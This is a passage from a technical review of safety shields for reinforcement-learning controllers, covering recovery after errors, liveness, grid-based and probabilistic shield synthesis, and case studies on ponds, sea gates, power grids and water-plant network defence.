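The original shields of Bloem and colleagues correct a system's outputs using only the safety rules, with no model of the environment or the system. Such a shield should also return control to the system soon after an error, which is hard because the shield has no information about what the faulty system was supposed to output.

Take the traffic lights for a highway and a farm road, which may never both be green and must both be red before green passes from one to the other. The first letter in each cell is the highway's light, and the second is the farm road's:

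| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | RR | GG | GR | GR | RR |
| Shield A | RR | RG | RR | GR | RR |
| Shield B | RR | RR | GR | GR | RR |

At step 2 the controller gives both roads green. Shield A leaves only the farm road green. The controller's output at step 3 is acceptable by itself, but it would now switch green directly from the farm road to the highway, so shield A has to intervene again. Shield B instead turns both lights red at step 2. Either road may have green after that, so shield B can pass on the controller's next output unchanged.

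A shield is *k-stabilizing* if it deviates from the system's outputs for at most $k$ consecutive steps after each error, counting the step of the error. In this trace, shield B needs one step and shield A needs two. To find the smallest possible $k$, the synthesis tool tracks every state a correct output could have led to and solves a game in which each recovery must end.

For some rules, no shield can guarantee recovery within a fixed number of steps, because the system's later outputs can force the shield to keep deviating from them indefinitely. An *admissible* shield still guarantees the fastest recovery wherever a guarantee is possible. Elsewhere, it picks the correction that would end soonest if the system's later outputs and inputs were favorable. Bloem and colleagues tried nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter. Six had k-stabilizing shields, with limits of two to five steps, and the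 other three had only admissible ones.

Another test used an arbiter with a planted bug that made it start a data transfer one step too early. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter acted as if the transfer had begun and started nothing else until it would have finished. A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually avoids this problem because it chooses each action from the plant's actual state. A controller that remembers its own proposals could still assume that a blocked action had been carried out, so it should receive the executed action as an input.

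### When the safe controller does nothing useful

A safety shield lets a controller keep every signal at a station red forever. Adding the rule "every train eventually gets its route" wouldn't help, because a shield intervenes only when it must to prevent a violation, and without a deadline the controller can always wait one more step without breaking the rule.

A shield's corrections can destroy progress that the system was making. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, an arbiter must grant exactly one of two resources after certain requests, but it always grants both. If the shield always withdraws resource 1, that resource is never available, although the arbiter kept granting it. A *liveness-preserving* shield must meet a requirement such as "resource 1 is granted again and again" whenever the system's own outputs would have met it. Here it could alternate which resource it withdraws.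 A learner behind this shield would need to observe which resource is next, for the same reason that it needs the valve's timer. The shield doesn't create progress that the system wasn't making, so an idle system can stay idle.

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. Bloem and colleagues built a shield that ensures a required event happens within 256 steps, and synthesizing it took less than 40 seconds. The engineer has to choose a deadline that a controller can always meet, and the shield may wait until the last moment to enforce it.

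Without a deadline, a shield can keep the goal reachable and leave the learner to reach it. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this works if the learner keeps trying every allowed action with some probability, as many do during training. Engineers often switch this exploration off after training, and then the argument no longer applies. Another approach assigns penalties to delay and to interference, and the shield steps in when the penalty for delay exceeds the penalty for interference.

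*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that makes an already trained controller progress towards its goal. The method suits controllers that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. The shield removes unsafe actions and raises the probabilities of actions that lead towards the goal. It identifies these actions using a *strategy template*, a compact description of many winning strategies that breaks the distant goal down into local choices.

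An adjustable parameter sets how strongly the shield steers the controller. For a robot that must keep returning to a charging station, an operator could set it low while the battery is full and raise it as the battery runs down. The loss of reward can be made arbitrarily small if the robot can get from any state in the winning region to any other. The shield needs a map of the possible moves but not their probabilities. This seems the most practical of the remedies for a trained controller, though it was demonstrated on a robot in a small grid world.

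### From environment to trained controller with TempestPy

Tempest is a tool that synthesizes shields for plants with random behaviour. Until recently, its users had to read its output table into their learning software by hand. TempestPy, the Python library from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, makes the connection for them. With the accompanying grid worlds, called MiniGridSafe, the work goes as follows:

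1. **Environment.** The user lays out a grid with walls, lava and slippery tiles, and may add other actors. Each actor follows a list of tasks, such as going to a certain cell or following the learner.
2. **Model.** The command `write_prism()` translates the grid into PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. A grid with other actors becomes a game against them.
3. **Safety property.** The user writes a query such as `Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"]`, which asks for the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the lava.
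4. **Shield.** A component called `ShieldFactory` calculates this probability for every action in every state, once, before training starts. The user sets the highest acceptable risk, and the shield blocks actions above it.
5. **Wrapper.** `PreShieldWrapper` passes the allowed actions to the learner as a yes-or-no mask. `PostShieldWrapper` replaces unsafe proposals instead. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the learner rates highest.
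6. **Training.** With the pre-shield, the user trains a masked algorithm such as MaskablePPO from the Stable-Baselines library. The post-shield works with any algorithm.

For any other plant, the engineer has to write by hand both the PRISM model and the function that translates observations into the model's states, which is still most of the work.

The library's developers compared shielded and unshielded learners on two grids, with five runs for each setting. On a slippery path beside lava, the shields allowed a risk of 1 or 0.1 per cent. The shielded learners earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. On the other grid, an opponent patrolled the route to the goal and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never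 learned to avoid the opponent. Both grids had to be small because Tempest currently stores every state of the model individually.

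## Shields for continuous industrial processes

An oil volume or a voltage can take any value in a range, so computing a shield for a plant with such quantities first requires building a finite game that approximates it. A grid world is easier to model because it is already divided into cells. The water tank was also an easy case because its flow limits directly gave the possible moves between levels. When a plant follows differential equations, working out the possible moves takes most of the effort.

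### Dividing the plant's states into cells

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* presents a method for plants whose state changes continuously between the controller's decisions and sometimes jumps. Its running example is a bouncing ball. The state consists of the ball's height and velocity, and the velocity jumps at each bounce. Every tenth of a second, the controller decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses some speed at each bounce, and the controller must never let it come to rest.

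The tool builds the shield in four steps:

1. It divides the range of possible states into equal cells. With a cell size of 0.01, each cell covers one centimetre of height and 0.01 metres per second of velocity.
2. It marks every cell that is not entirely safe as lost.
3. For each remaining cell and each action, it estimates which cells the plant could be in at the next decision.
4. It solves the safety game on the cells with the same backward algorithm as for the tank. The finished shield looks up the allowed actions for the current cell.

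If step 3 finds every cell the plant can reach, the shield keeps the modelled plant safe at each decision. This does not rule out an overflow that begins and ends between two decisions. An engineer can guard against this by having the controller decide more often or by adding a margin at the limits.

Step 3 is the difficult one because an exact answer can take doubly exponential time even for the ball, and for some nonlinear plants no algorithm can always give one. The tool therefore picks evenly spaced starting points in each cell, simulates the plant from each point until the next decision, and records where it ends up. With four points per dimension, the ball needs 16 simulations for each combination of cell and action. If the plant behaves randomly, the tool can use the worst case, such as the bounce that loses the most speed.

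Sampling can miss a move from one band to another. Suppose the tool divides the water tank into bands of 10 litres and samples the band from 80 to 90 litres at 82.5 and 87.5. One second of full inflow raises these levels to 84.5 and 89.5, so the tool records no move out of the band. The resulting shield would let the valve stay open until the tank overflowed. With four sample points, the highest would be 88.75 litres. The same inflow would raise this level to 90.75, so the tool would find the move.

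### Cell size, computing time and caution

Large cells make a shield cautious or impossible, as wide bands did for the water tank. But halving the cell size along each dimension quadruples the number of cells in a plant with two continuous quantities and multiplies it by eight in a plant with three.

Two of the test cases model industrial equipment. In one, a pump feeds oil into a storage vessel, and consumers draw it off in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds with random deviations. The volume must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and the learner tries to keep it low to reduce wear. After switching off, the pump must stay off for two seconds, so the shield must block some switching decisions well before the vessel is empty, as it did with the tank's valve.

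The other is a DC-DC boost converter, a circuit that raises 10 volts to 15 by alternately storing energy in an inductor and releasing it. Its output must stay within half a volt of 15, and the learner is trained to switch as rarely as possible.

| Plant | Cell size | Number of cells | Points per dimension | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min | No shield |
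| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min | No violation in tests |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | No violation in tests |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | No violation in tests |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3 | 2 min | No shield |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 | 9 min | No violation in tests |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min | No violation in tests |

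For the oil pump, larger cells gave no shield, while smaller cells gave a working one but took about ten times as long to compute. For the converter with the largest cells, sampling two points per dimension gave a shield that passed every test. Adding a third point revealed moves that put the starting state outside the winning region, so the first shield existed only because the sampling had missed those moves. Two errors probably cancelled out, since large cells make the game harder than controlling the real plant and missed moves make it easier. An engineer who gets a shield from a few samples should add more samples and check that a shield still exists.

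### A proof or a million episodes

Reachability analysis replaces the sampled simulations with a calculation. It starts from a whole cell and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the plant can reach by the next decision. Sampling can miss some of these states, so a shield that relies on it may allow a dangerous action. The computed set is usually somewhat too large, so the shield may block safe actions, but it can't allow a dangerous one.

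A proved shield takes much longer to compute. For the ball with a cell size of 0.01, sampling with four points per dimension took 19 minutes, while the reachability tool JuliaReach took 41 hours. JuliaReach had to split each tenth of a second into 100 smaller steps. With 50 steps, it ran for more than 24 hours and found no shield. The two methods' shields largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious. The ball is a favourable case for reachability analysis because its equations are linear.

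A sampled shield comes without a proof, so the study tested each one with a million episodes. The controller in these tests picked actions at random, since a trained controller might rarely challenge the shield. The tests caught one faulty shield, for the ball with larger cells and only two points per dimension. If $N$ independent episodes contain no violation, then with 99 per cent confidence the chance of a violation in a single episode is at most

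$$1-0.01^{1/N}\approx\frac{4.6}{N}.$$

For a million episodes, this is 4.6 in a million, which is consistent with the reported safety of at least 99.9995 per cent for the pump and the converter.

This test result is more reassuring when episodes are longer. The study measures costs over 120 seconds for the pump and 120 microseconds for the converter. If the test episodes were equally long, a million of them would add up to almost four years of pumping but only two minutes of converter operation. The result would then be compatible with about one violation a year in the pump and one every 26 seconds in the converter.

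Random actions and disturbances also seldom combine to produce the worst case, which a proof would cover. One compromise is to compute the shield by sampling and then verify it formally, but the paper leaves the verification to future work.

### Writing rules directly over numbers

Another approach avoids cells by letting the rules compare numbers. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend LTL so that a formula can contain statements such as $y\leq x$ as well as yes-or-no variables. The "theory" in the title is the kind of arithmetic that the comparisons use. Their example has two rules:

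$$G\big(x<10\rightarrow X(y>9)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad G\big(x\geq10\rightarrow y\leq x\big).$$

The environment picks the whole number $x$, and the controller picks the whole number $y$. If $x$ is 5 now and 10 at the next step, $y$ must then be above 9 and at most 10. If the controller proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10. A controller that always picks 10 satisfies both rules, so they are realizable.

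To solve the game, the tool replaces the three comparisons $x<10$, $y>9$ and $y\leq x$ with yes-or-no variables. The controller can't set these freely, because arithmetic rules out some combinations. When $x$ is 5, for example, no $y$ is both above 9 and at most $x$. The tool groups the values of $x$ that leave the controller the same options:

| Value of $x$ | What the controller can choose |
|---|---|
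| 10 or more | $y$ at most 9, $y$ from 10 to $x$, or $y$ above $x$ |
| Exactly 9 | $y$ at most 9, or $y$ above 9 |
| 8 or less | $y$ at most $x$, $y$ above $x$ but at most 9, or $y$ above 9 |

The infinitely many possible inputs now fall into three cases, and an ordinary LTL tool can solve the resulting game. While the plant runs, the shield determines which case applies and checks the controller's proposal. If the proposal is unsafe, an arithmetic solver computes a replacement, and the engineer can ask for the safe value closest to the proposal.

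The preparation takes much more computation as the number of comparisons grows. With $n$ comparisons there are $2^n$ combinations of answers, and up to $2^{2^n}$ sets of combinations that some input might leave open. Three comparisons give 256 sets, although only three of them can occur in the example. To save time, a tool can drop a case that gives the controller strictly more options than another case. For instance, it could treat every $x$ below 9 as 9. The shield remains safe, but if $x$ is 0, it overrides a proposal of 2 even when neither rule forbids it.

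Calling a solver also takes time while the plant is running. On 13 specifications from earlier work, Rodríguez and colleagues' method took 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the earlier method. Requiring the closest safe value raised the average only to 0.17 milliseconds. That is fast enough for most industrial processes but too slow for the converter, because one correction would take longer than its entire 120-microsecond run.

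A more basic limitation for plants is that each comparison concerns the values at a single step, so an engineer can't write a rule that the next water level equals the current level plus the inflow. The engineer could instead list the possible moves between ranges of levels, but those ranges are cells again. Rules over numbers therefore suit limits on a controller's outputs better than they suit tanks and pipes, where the current action determines later levels. The rules must also use only arithmetic that a solver can always decide.

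### A storm water pond near Aarhus

A storm water pond holds back rainwater from streets and roofs so that it doesn't all reach the nearest stream at once. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) models an existing pond in Denmark with an outlet flow fixed at 95 litres a second. The safety rule is that the pond must never overflow. Within that limit, the controller should keep the water high so that polluting particles have more time to sink.

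The study used Uppaal Stratego, the tool also used for the railway games. Once an hour, a controller trained by Q-learning set the flow to 25, 100 or 150 per cent of the fixed flow. The simulated rain followed three days of records from September 2019, with an uncertainty of 10 per cent.

When the water started 100 centimetres above its permanent level, the pond overflowed in one of ten runs with the fixed outlet. The learned controller prevented overflow by keeping the water lower, but this made the measure of lost sedimentation 22 per cent worse. When the water started at its permanent level, the learned controller improved this measure by 18 per cent. When it started 150 centimetres above that level, the tool found no safe strategy, which operators could use as an early flood warning.

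The paper describes a safe strategy that the tool synthesizes before learning begins. According to a footnote, however, the implementation made the overflow rule part of the learning query, so the evidence for safety seems to come from simulated runs rather than a separately computed shield. The specification also omits the pond's permitted outflow of 95 litres a second. The widest outlet setting releases about 142, so a controller could obey the only formal rule and still breach the permit.

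### The sea gates at Hvide Sande

Fourteen gates separate Ringkøbing Fjord, on the Danish west coast, from the North Sea. Operators currently work them by hand. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, list three safety rules:

- The fjord's level must stay between 0 and 25 centimetres above a reference height.
- Seawater may enter only when the wind is above 8 metres per second, which is strong enough to mix it in, though one gate may stay open for fish.
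- The gates must be closed when the water levels on the two sides differ by more than a metre, because the force could damage them.

The controller should also let fish migrate, keep boats from waiting and move the gates as rarely as possible. These goals conflict, since closing the gates for a boat also stops the fish.

The level rule and the one-metre rule could also conflict if the sea stayed too high for the fjord to drain. By a rough estimate from the model's figures, the streams raise the fjord by about 2.6 centimetres a day in January when the gates are closed, so it would take more than nine days to rise from the bottom of the permitted range to the top. A shield could therefore enforce both rules through an ordinary storm, provided it kept the fjord low beforehand and the rainfall was not extreme.

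Kristjansen and colleagues leave building a shield to future work. Their model enforces the wind and one-metre rules by offering the controller only actions that comply with them. Breaking the level rule only incurs a penalty, with a weight of a million. The system has no component synthesized in advance to protect the level, and none that simulates each action before the gates move. Instead, it can learn a new controller whenever a forecast arrives, every six hours, by spending about an hour on Q-learning in a simulation of the next three days.

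The baseline is a set of fixed rules that follows the operators' guidelines and ignores the forecast. Both controllers ran on simulations of three periods from 2018:

| Period | Time in range, fixed rules | Time in range, learned | Gate changes, fixed rules | Gate changes, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sea levels | 63% | 100% | 26 | 40 |
| Low sea levels | 82% | 100% | 36 | 37 |
| High sea levels | 77% | 100% | 26 | 32 |

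The difference is smaller than the percentages suggest. In the normal and low periods, the fixed rules keep draining the fjord until its level reaches exactly 0, so it sometimes falls below the range, but by no more than 2 millimetres. Stopping a centimetre earlier would probably have prevented most of these violations. In the high period, the fjord rose 2 centimetres above the range. The learned controllers also had nearly perfect forecasts, because the training data were the actual sea levels with errors of at most 5 millimetres.

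To test how well a penalty keeps the water level within its range, Kristjansen and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each period with each of six penalty weights, from ten to a million. With the worst controller, the level was outside the range about 0.55 per cent of the time, by a few millimetres. Almost all violations came from weights below 1,000, but higher weights made boats wait longer, in the worst cases more than 40 minutes, and the researchers call the choice of weights "a political matter".

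### Checking each action on a simulated power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) checks actions while the system runs instead of computing a shield beforehand. The safety rule is that no transmission line may exceed its limit, a loading of 1. When the learned controller proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line to redirect power, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would be overloaded, the shield rejects the action and leaves the grid as it is.

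The controllers trained with PPO on a small grid in Grid2Op, a simulator for research on grid control. The table shows the averages over 20 episodes in which a line failed, with a maximum of 200 steps each:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| PPO with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

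The shield tripled the survival time of the simple controller. But peak loading averaged 1.14, which is above the limit, so the shield did not provide the hard guarantee that Malik describes. A check one step ahead can come too late because, after a line fails, every option may overload another line, including doing nothing.

The two-level controller, in which a learned policy sets goals for the layout of the grid, stayed within the limit on average. Its shield rejected only one action every four episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from the policy. On a much larger grid that none of the controllers had trained on, PPO without a shield survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system. Malik suggests that future versions simulate several steps ahead.

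### Network defence with a digital twin

A runtime check works better when taking no action is safe. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) protect a water treatment plant's network by changing its devices' addresses every few minutes, so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. A badly timed change can delay a command and leave a valve or pump in the wrong state for half a second. The safety rule requires two tank levels and the water's acidity to stay within their alarm limits.

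The learner, again PPO, sets how often to change the addresses and how thoroughly to shuffle them. Before each change, a digital twin forecasts the state of the plant over the next ten seconds. The twin is a neural network trained on five days of records from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. The shield accepts the change only if the forecast stays inside the alarm limits with a margin for error. Otherwise it keeps the current addresses. This is harmless because the plant's ordinary control loops continue unchanged, whereas an overloaded power grid requires intervention.

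The table compares results from 50 simulated runs of half an hour. A probe is an intruder's attempt to reach a device:

| Defence | Successful probes | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 0 |
| Learned, no digital twin | 12.4% | 5 |
| Learned, with digital twin | 14.8% | 0 |

The shield gave up a little security because it blocked some address changes. The difference between five violations and none just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.056$). Removing the shield from the system led to eight violations, which is further evidence that the shield prevents them. But 50 runs without a violation are a small sample, and Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent of runs, which would mean nearly three violations a day in a plant running all day.

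Training a digital twin on plant records also gives intruders a new way to attack the shield. When attackers tampered with a tenth of those records, the shield let a harmful change through in about 79 per cent of trials. A second check, which compares a tank's inflow and outflow with the change in its level, reduced this to 12 per cent.

Forecasting during operation takes longer than looking up an action in a table. On a workstation, the twin needed less than 9 milliseconds for a batch of 32 forecasts, well within its 50-millisecond limit. A Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, took 105 milliseconds. Projecting from these measurements suggests that it should take about 18 milliseconds to make the three forecasts needed for one decision.

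### The gap between models and working plants

None of these studies used a learned controller to run a working plant. The oil pump and the converter were models, the pond and fjord experiments simulated real sites, and Malik's grids existed only in Grid2Op. *BALLAST* ran on an emulated network connected to a simulator of the SWaT testbed. The results don't show how a learned controller behaves in a real plant when constrained by formally derived limits. The Boeing 777's two flight controllers are in real use, but neither is learned.

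Some obstacles are specific to each site. Goorden and colleagues would like to validate their controller on real data, but measurements of water levels in ponds are scarce. A real power grid would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator that Malik's shield uses before every action. At Ringkøbing Fjord, the model assumes that the water surface is flat, but strong wind can push the water to one end and make sensor readings differ by 70 centimetres, when the whole permitted range is only 25 centimetres.

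## Shields when the plant is uncertain or its model is learned from data

A shield computed by solving a game guards against everything the model allows, however unlikely, which is a problem when equipment can fail. Suppose the water tank's inlet valve jams open once in ten million operations. A model that omits this fault is too optimistic. If the model includes it, the environment can jam the valve the first time it opens, and the controller must open it eventually to keep the tank from running dry. The winning region is then empty, so no shield exists, although the real tank might run for years without trouble. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma for sensors and actuators in general, and proposes assigning such faults a probability and keeping the risk of a violation low.

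A shield can handle some kinds of uncertainty without probabilities. If the sensors only partly reveal the plant's state, the shield can allow for every state the plant could be in, as it does when readings are delayed. Carr, Jansen and colleagues prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that such a shield needs only a list of the possible transitions. If the rules only forbid bad states, the list can include transitions that never occur. But the shield still needs an action that is safe in the worst case, and no such action exists if a valve can jam.

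### A limit on risk

A probabilistic shield allows an action if the probability of a violation within $h$ steps, counting that action as the first, is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. This probability assumes that the controller acts as safely as possible after the action. The horizon $h$ is finite because an event with a small probability at every step eventually happens. The review suggests setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

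Let $x_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in every unsafe state, and $x_0(s)=0$ in every other state. For the remaining cases,

$$r_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{k-1}(s'),\qquad x_k(s)=\min_a r_k(s,a).$$

The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $r_h(s,a)\leq\varepsilon$. The computing time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

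As an example, take a tank with three states: normal, high and overflowing. At a normal level, the controller can fill slowly, with a 10 per cent chance of a high level at the next step, or quickly, with a 50 per cent chance. At a high level it can only drain. The drain returns the level to normal 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the tank overflows. The risks are:

| Steps | Normal, fill slowly | Normal, fill quickly | High, drain |
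|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.109 |

Quick filling, for example, leads to a high or a normal level with equal probability. When three steps remain, quick filling leaves two, so its risk is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.01=0.055$.

With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of three steps, the shield allows slow filling and blocks quick filling. With a horizon of two steps, it allows both. When the tank level is high, the only available action has a three-step risk of 0.109, which exceeds the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback, such as allowing the least risky action. A worst-case shield would never let the plant reach such a state, but a probabilistic shield will if the probability of reaching it is low enough. Even the safest policy lets this tank overflow after 110 steps on average, so over an unlimited horizon the risk is 1 whatever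 the controller does.

A shield can also judge each action relative to the safest one available. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the threshold is 0.6 and the safest action has a 0.75 probability of staying safe. An absolute threshold allows actions with a probability of at least 0.6, while a relative one allows anything down to $0.6\times0.75=0.45$. A relative threshold always leaves the controller at least one action, but the probability it requires is lowest in the most dangerous states.

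### How permitted risks add up

A shield that checks each action separately can let the controller exceed the risk limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a thought experiment in which the probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1. At every step the controller can choose action A or a riskier action B, and any policy that takes B at most once meets the limit. Suppose, for example, that B causes a violation with probability 0.1 each time and A never does. The shield allows B at every step, because the risk from that step onward would be only 0.1 if the controller took A afterwards. A controller that takes B all four times causes a violation with probability $1-0.9^4\approx0.34$.

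The review considers three policies for a shield when the controller proposes B at the second step:

- Allow B, because the limit could still be met from here on. This is the easiest rule to compute, but the total risk can exceed the limit.
- Allow B only if the controller did not take it at the first step. The total risk stays within the limit, but such shields are hard to compute, and they restrict a controller because of earlier risks that did no harm.
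- Never allow B. This works here, but in other plants the same rule blocks every action even though safe policies exist.

The review's definition of a probabilistic shield follows from a preference for allowing B. Its threshold limits the risk from each decision onwards, assuming safe behaviour afterwards, rather than the risk of the whole run.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

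A worst-case shield can be both correct and minimally interfering. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield cannot always be both once some risk is acceptable. For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a plant with five states for which every shield either lets an unsafe policy through or interferes with a safe one.

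Suppose the probability of a violation may be at most 0.5, and the plant first moves to a left or a right branch with equal probability. On each branch, the controller can choose a safe action or a reckless one that always causes a violation. A controller that is reckless on only one branch has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but one that is reckless on both always causes a violation. Once the plant is on one branch, the run so far doesn't show what the controller would have done on the other. If the shield allows the reckless action on both branches, it lets through the controller that always causes a violation. If it blocks that action on either branch, it interferes with a controller whose total risk was acceptable.

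A shield therefore has to assume how the controller would have acted on the branches the plant did not take. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it allows both reckless actions in this example. Their *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but here it allows neither reckless action.

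Both shields keep a running total of risk, which works better when the plant has no such branches. In another of their examples, the controller can act safely or take a 10 per cent risk in each of the first two stages, and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk in the third. With a limit of 20 per cent, the controller can take one optional risk, for a total of 19 per cent, but not two, which would bring the total to 27.1 per cent. The optimistic shield allows the risk in the first stage and then blocks it in the second. The pessimistic shield blocks it in the first stage and allows it in the second, because the controller has by then taken one safe action.

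The remedy is to aim for a *saturated* shield, one that cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The plant with two branches has several. One allows the reckless action only on the left, another only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, though they have no algorithm that computes one directly. They approach it step by step:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
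2. Take an action from a log of the controller's runs, together with the history that led to it.
3. Calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed this action as well.
4. Keep the permission if that risk is within the limit, and go on to the next action.

The order in which permissions are granted matters, because an early one can use up risk that a more useful one would have needed. The log can also grow while the controller is running, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, it would allow reckless actions on the left branch in runs that reached the left branch, and on the right branch in runs that reached the right. Together, these permissions would again make a violation certain.

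Heck and colleagues compared this online shield with a worst-case shield and with one that blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by too much. The table shows results for a controller that ignored safety. "Risk" is the probability of a violation, and "allowed" is the share of proposed actions that the shield let through:

| Plant and limit | Worst-case, allowed | Per-action, risk | Per-action, allowed | Online, risk | Online, allowed |
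|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 10.0% | 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 77% | 47.9% | 100% | 4.7% | 84% |
| Small drone task, 20% | 21% | 24.0% | 100% | 16.0% | 54% |
| Large drone task, 20% | 16% | 13.9% | 92% | 19.7% | 73% |

The per-action shield often had no effect or did no better than the worst-case shield. In the large drone task it was safer and more permissive than the online shield, but an engineer could not have relied on that in advance. The online shield has to store histories, but it never needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory and handled at least about 700 queries a second, on models with up to 87,000 states.

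### The drone in the wind

The second drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested how much risk a shield should permit. In each cell of the grid, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions, but the drone learned faster and earned more reward with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield made it fly all the way around a building. The other two shields ruled out the most dangerous routes, so the drone had less to explore, but they still let it take the useful path between the buildings, slightly further from the walls.

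These shields assessed each action separately, so a threshold of 0.03 doesn't mean that at most 3 per cent of deliveries end in a collision. An engineer who needs to limit the collision risk over a whole delivery has to measure that risk or use a shield that tracks it.

### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

The shield described so far needs the correct probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. Using the observed frequencies directly is risky because an action that has caused no failure in 100 trials gets an estimated risk of zero, and the shield will allow it everywhere.

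Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a confidence interval for each probability instead. If $n$ trials produce no failure, their 95 per cent interval for the failure probability runs from 0 to $1-0.025^{1/n}$. The upper end is 31 per cent after 10 trials, 3.6 per cent after 100 and 0.02 per cent after 20,000. Each interval has to be wider to give 95 per cent confidence that all of them contain the true probabilities. In a model with 1,000 transitions, the upper end after 100 trials is then about 10 per cent.

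The shield then protects against an adversary that can pick any probabilities within these ranges. It also prevents risks from adding up by tracking a *violation budget*, which starts at the permitted probability of a violation. With each action, the controller submits a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the action only if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no larger than the current one. Each state's budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

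In the plant with two branches, a controller with a risk budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. It must make this choice before the plant branches, so the shield has the information that was missing in Heck and colleagues' proof. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove, without contradicting that impossibility result, that every policy their shield accepts is safe and that the best accepted policy earns almost as much as the best safe one. The safety guarantee carries over from the learned model to the real plant with the chosen confidence.

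No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, so the method needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

The experiments used two versions each of three problems, namely media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. When a shield existed, it met the safety threshold. It was cautious at first, but with more data its rewards approached those of a shield with the exact probabilities. Shields based on observed frequencies often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, with three random seeds. That is enough to reveal a bad shield but not to confirm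 a low violation rate such as 1 per cent, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

### Estimating a safe set from data

Sampling every action in every state is impossible when the state is continuous, such as a position and velocity. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown, so data from one state also help estimate the transition probabilities in others.

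One method looks for a set of states from which the controller can keep the plant inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This set is a probabilistic counterpart of the winning region. The algorithm shrinks the set of safe states pass by pass, as in the safety game. In each pass, it estimates the probability of staying inside the set by least squares, subtracts a margin for statistical error, and removes the states for which the result is below $1-\varepsilon$.

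The resulting set may seem to have the required property only because of chance patterns in the data, and checking it against the same data would not reveal this. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one data set to find a candidate and a fresh data set to certify it. If the candidate passes, it has the required property with the chosen confidence. Each later enlargement needs another fresh batch of data. For the proof to apply, the runs that produce this batch must not depend on the learned controller or its current shield. Since the current shield can't protect these runs, an engineer would have to use a simulator or a fixed policy already known to be safe.

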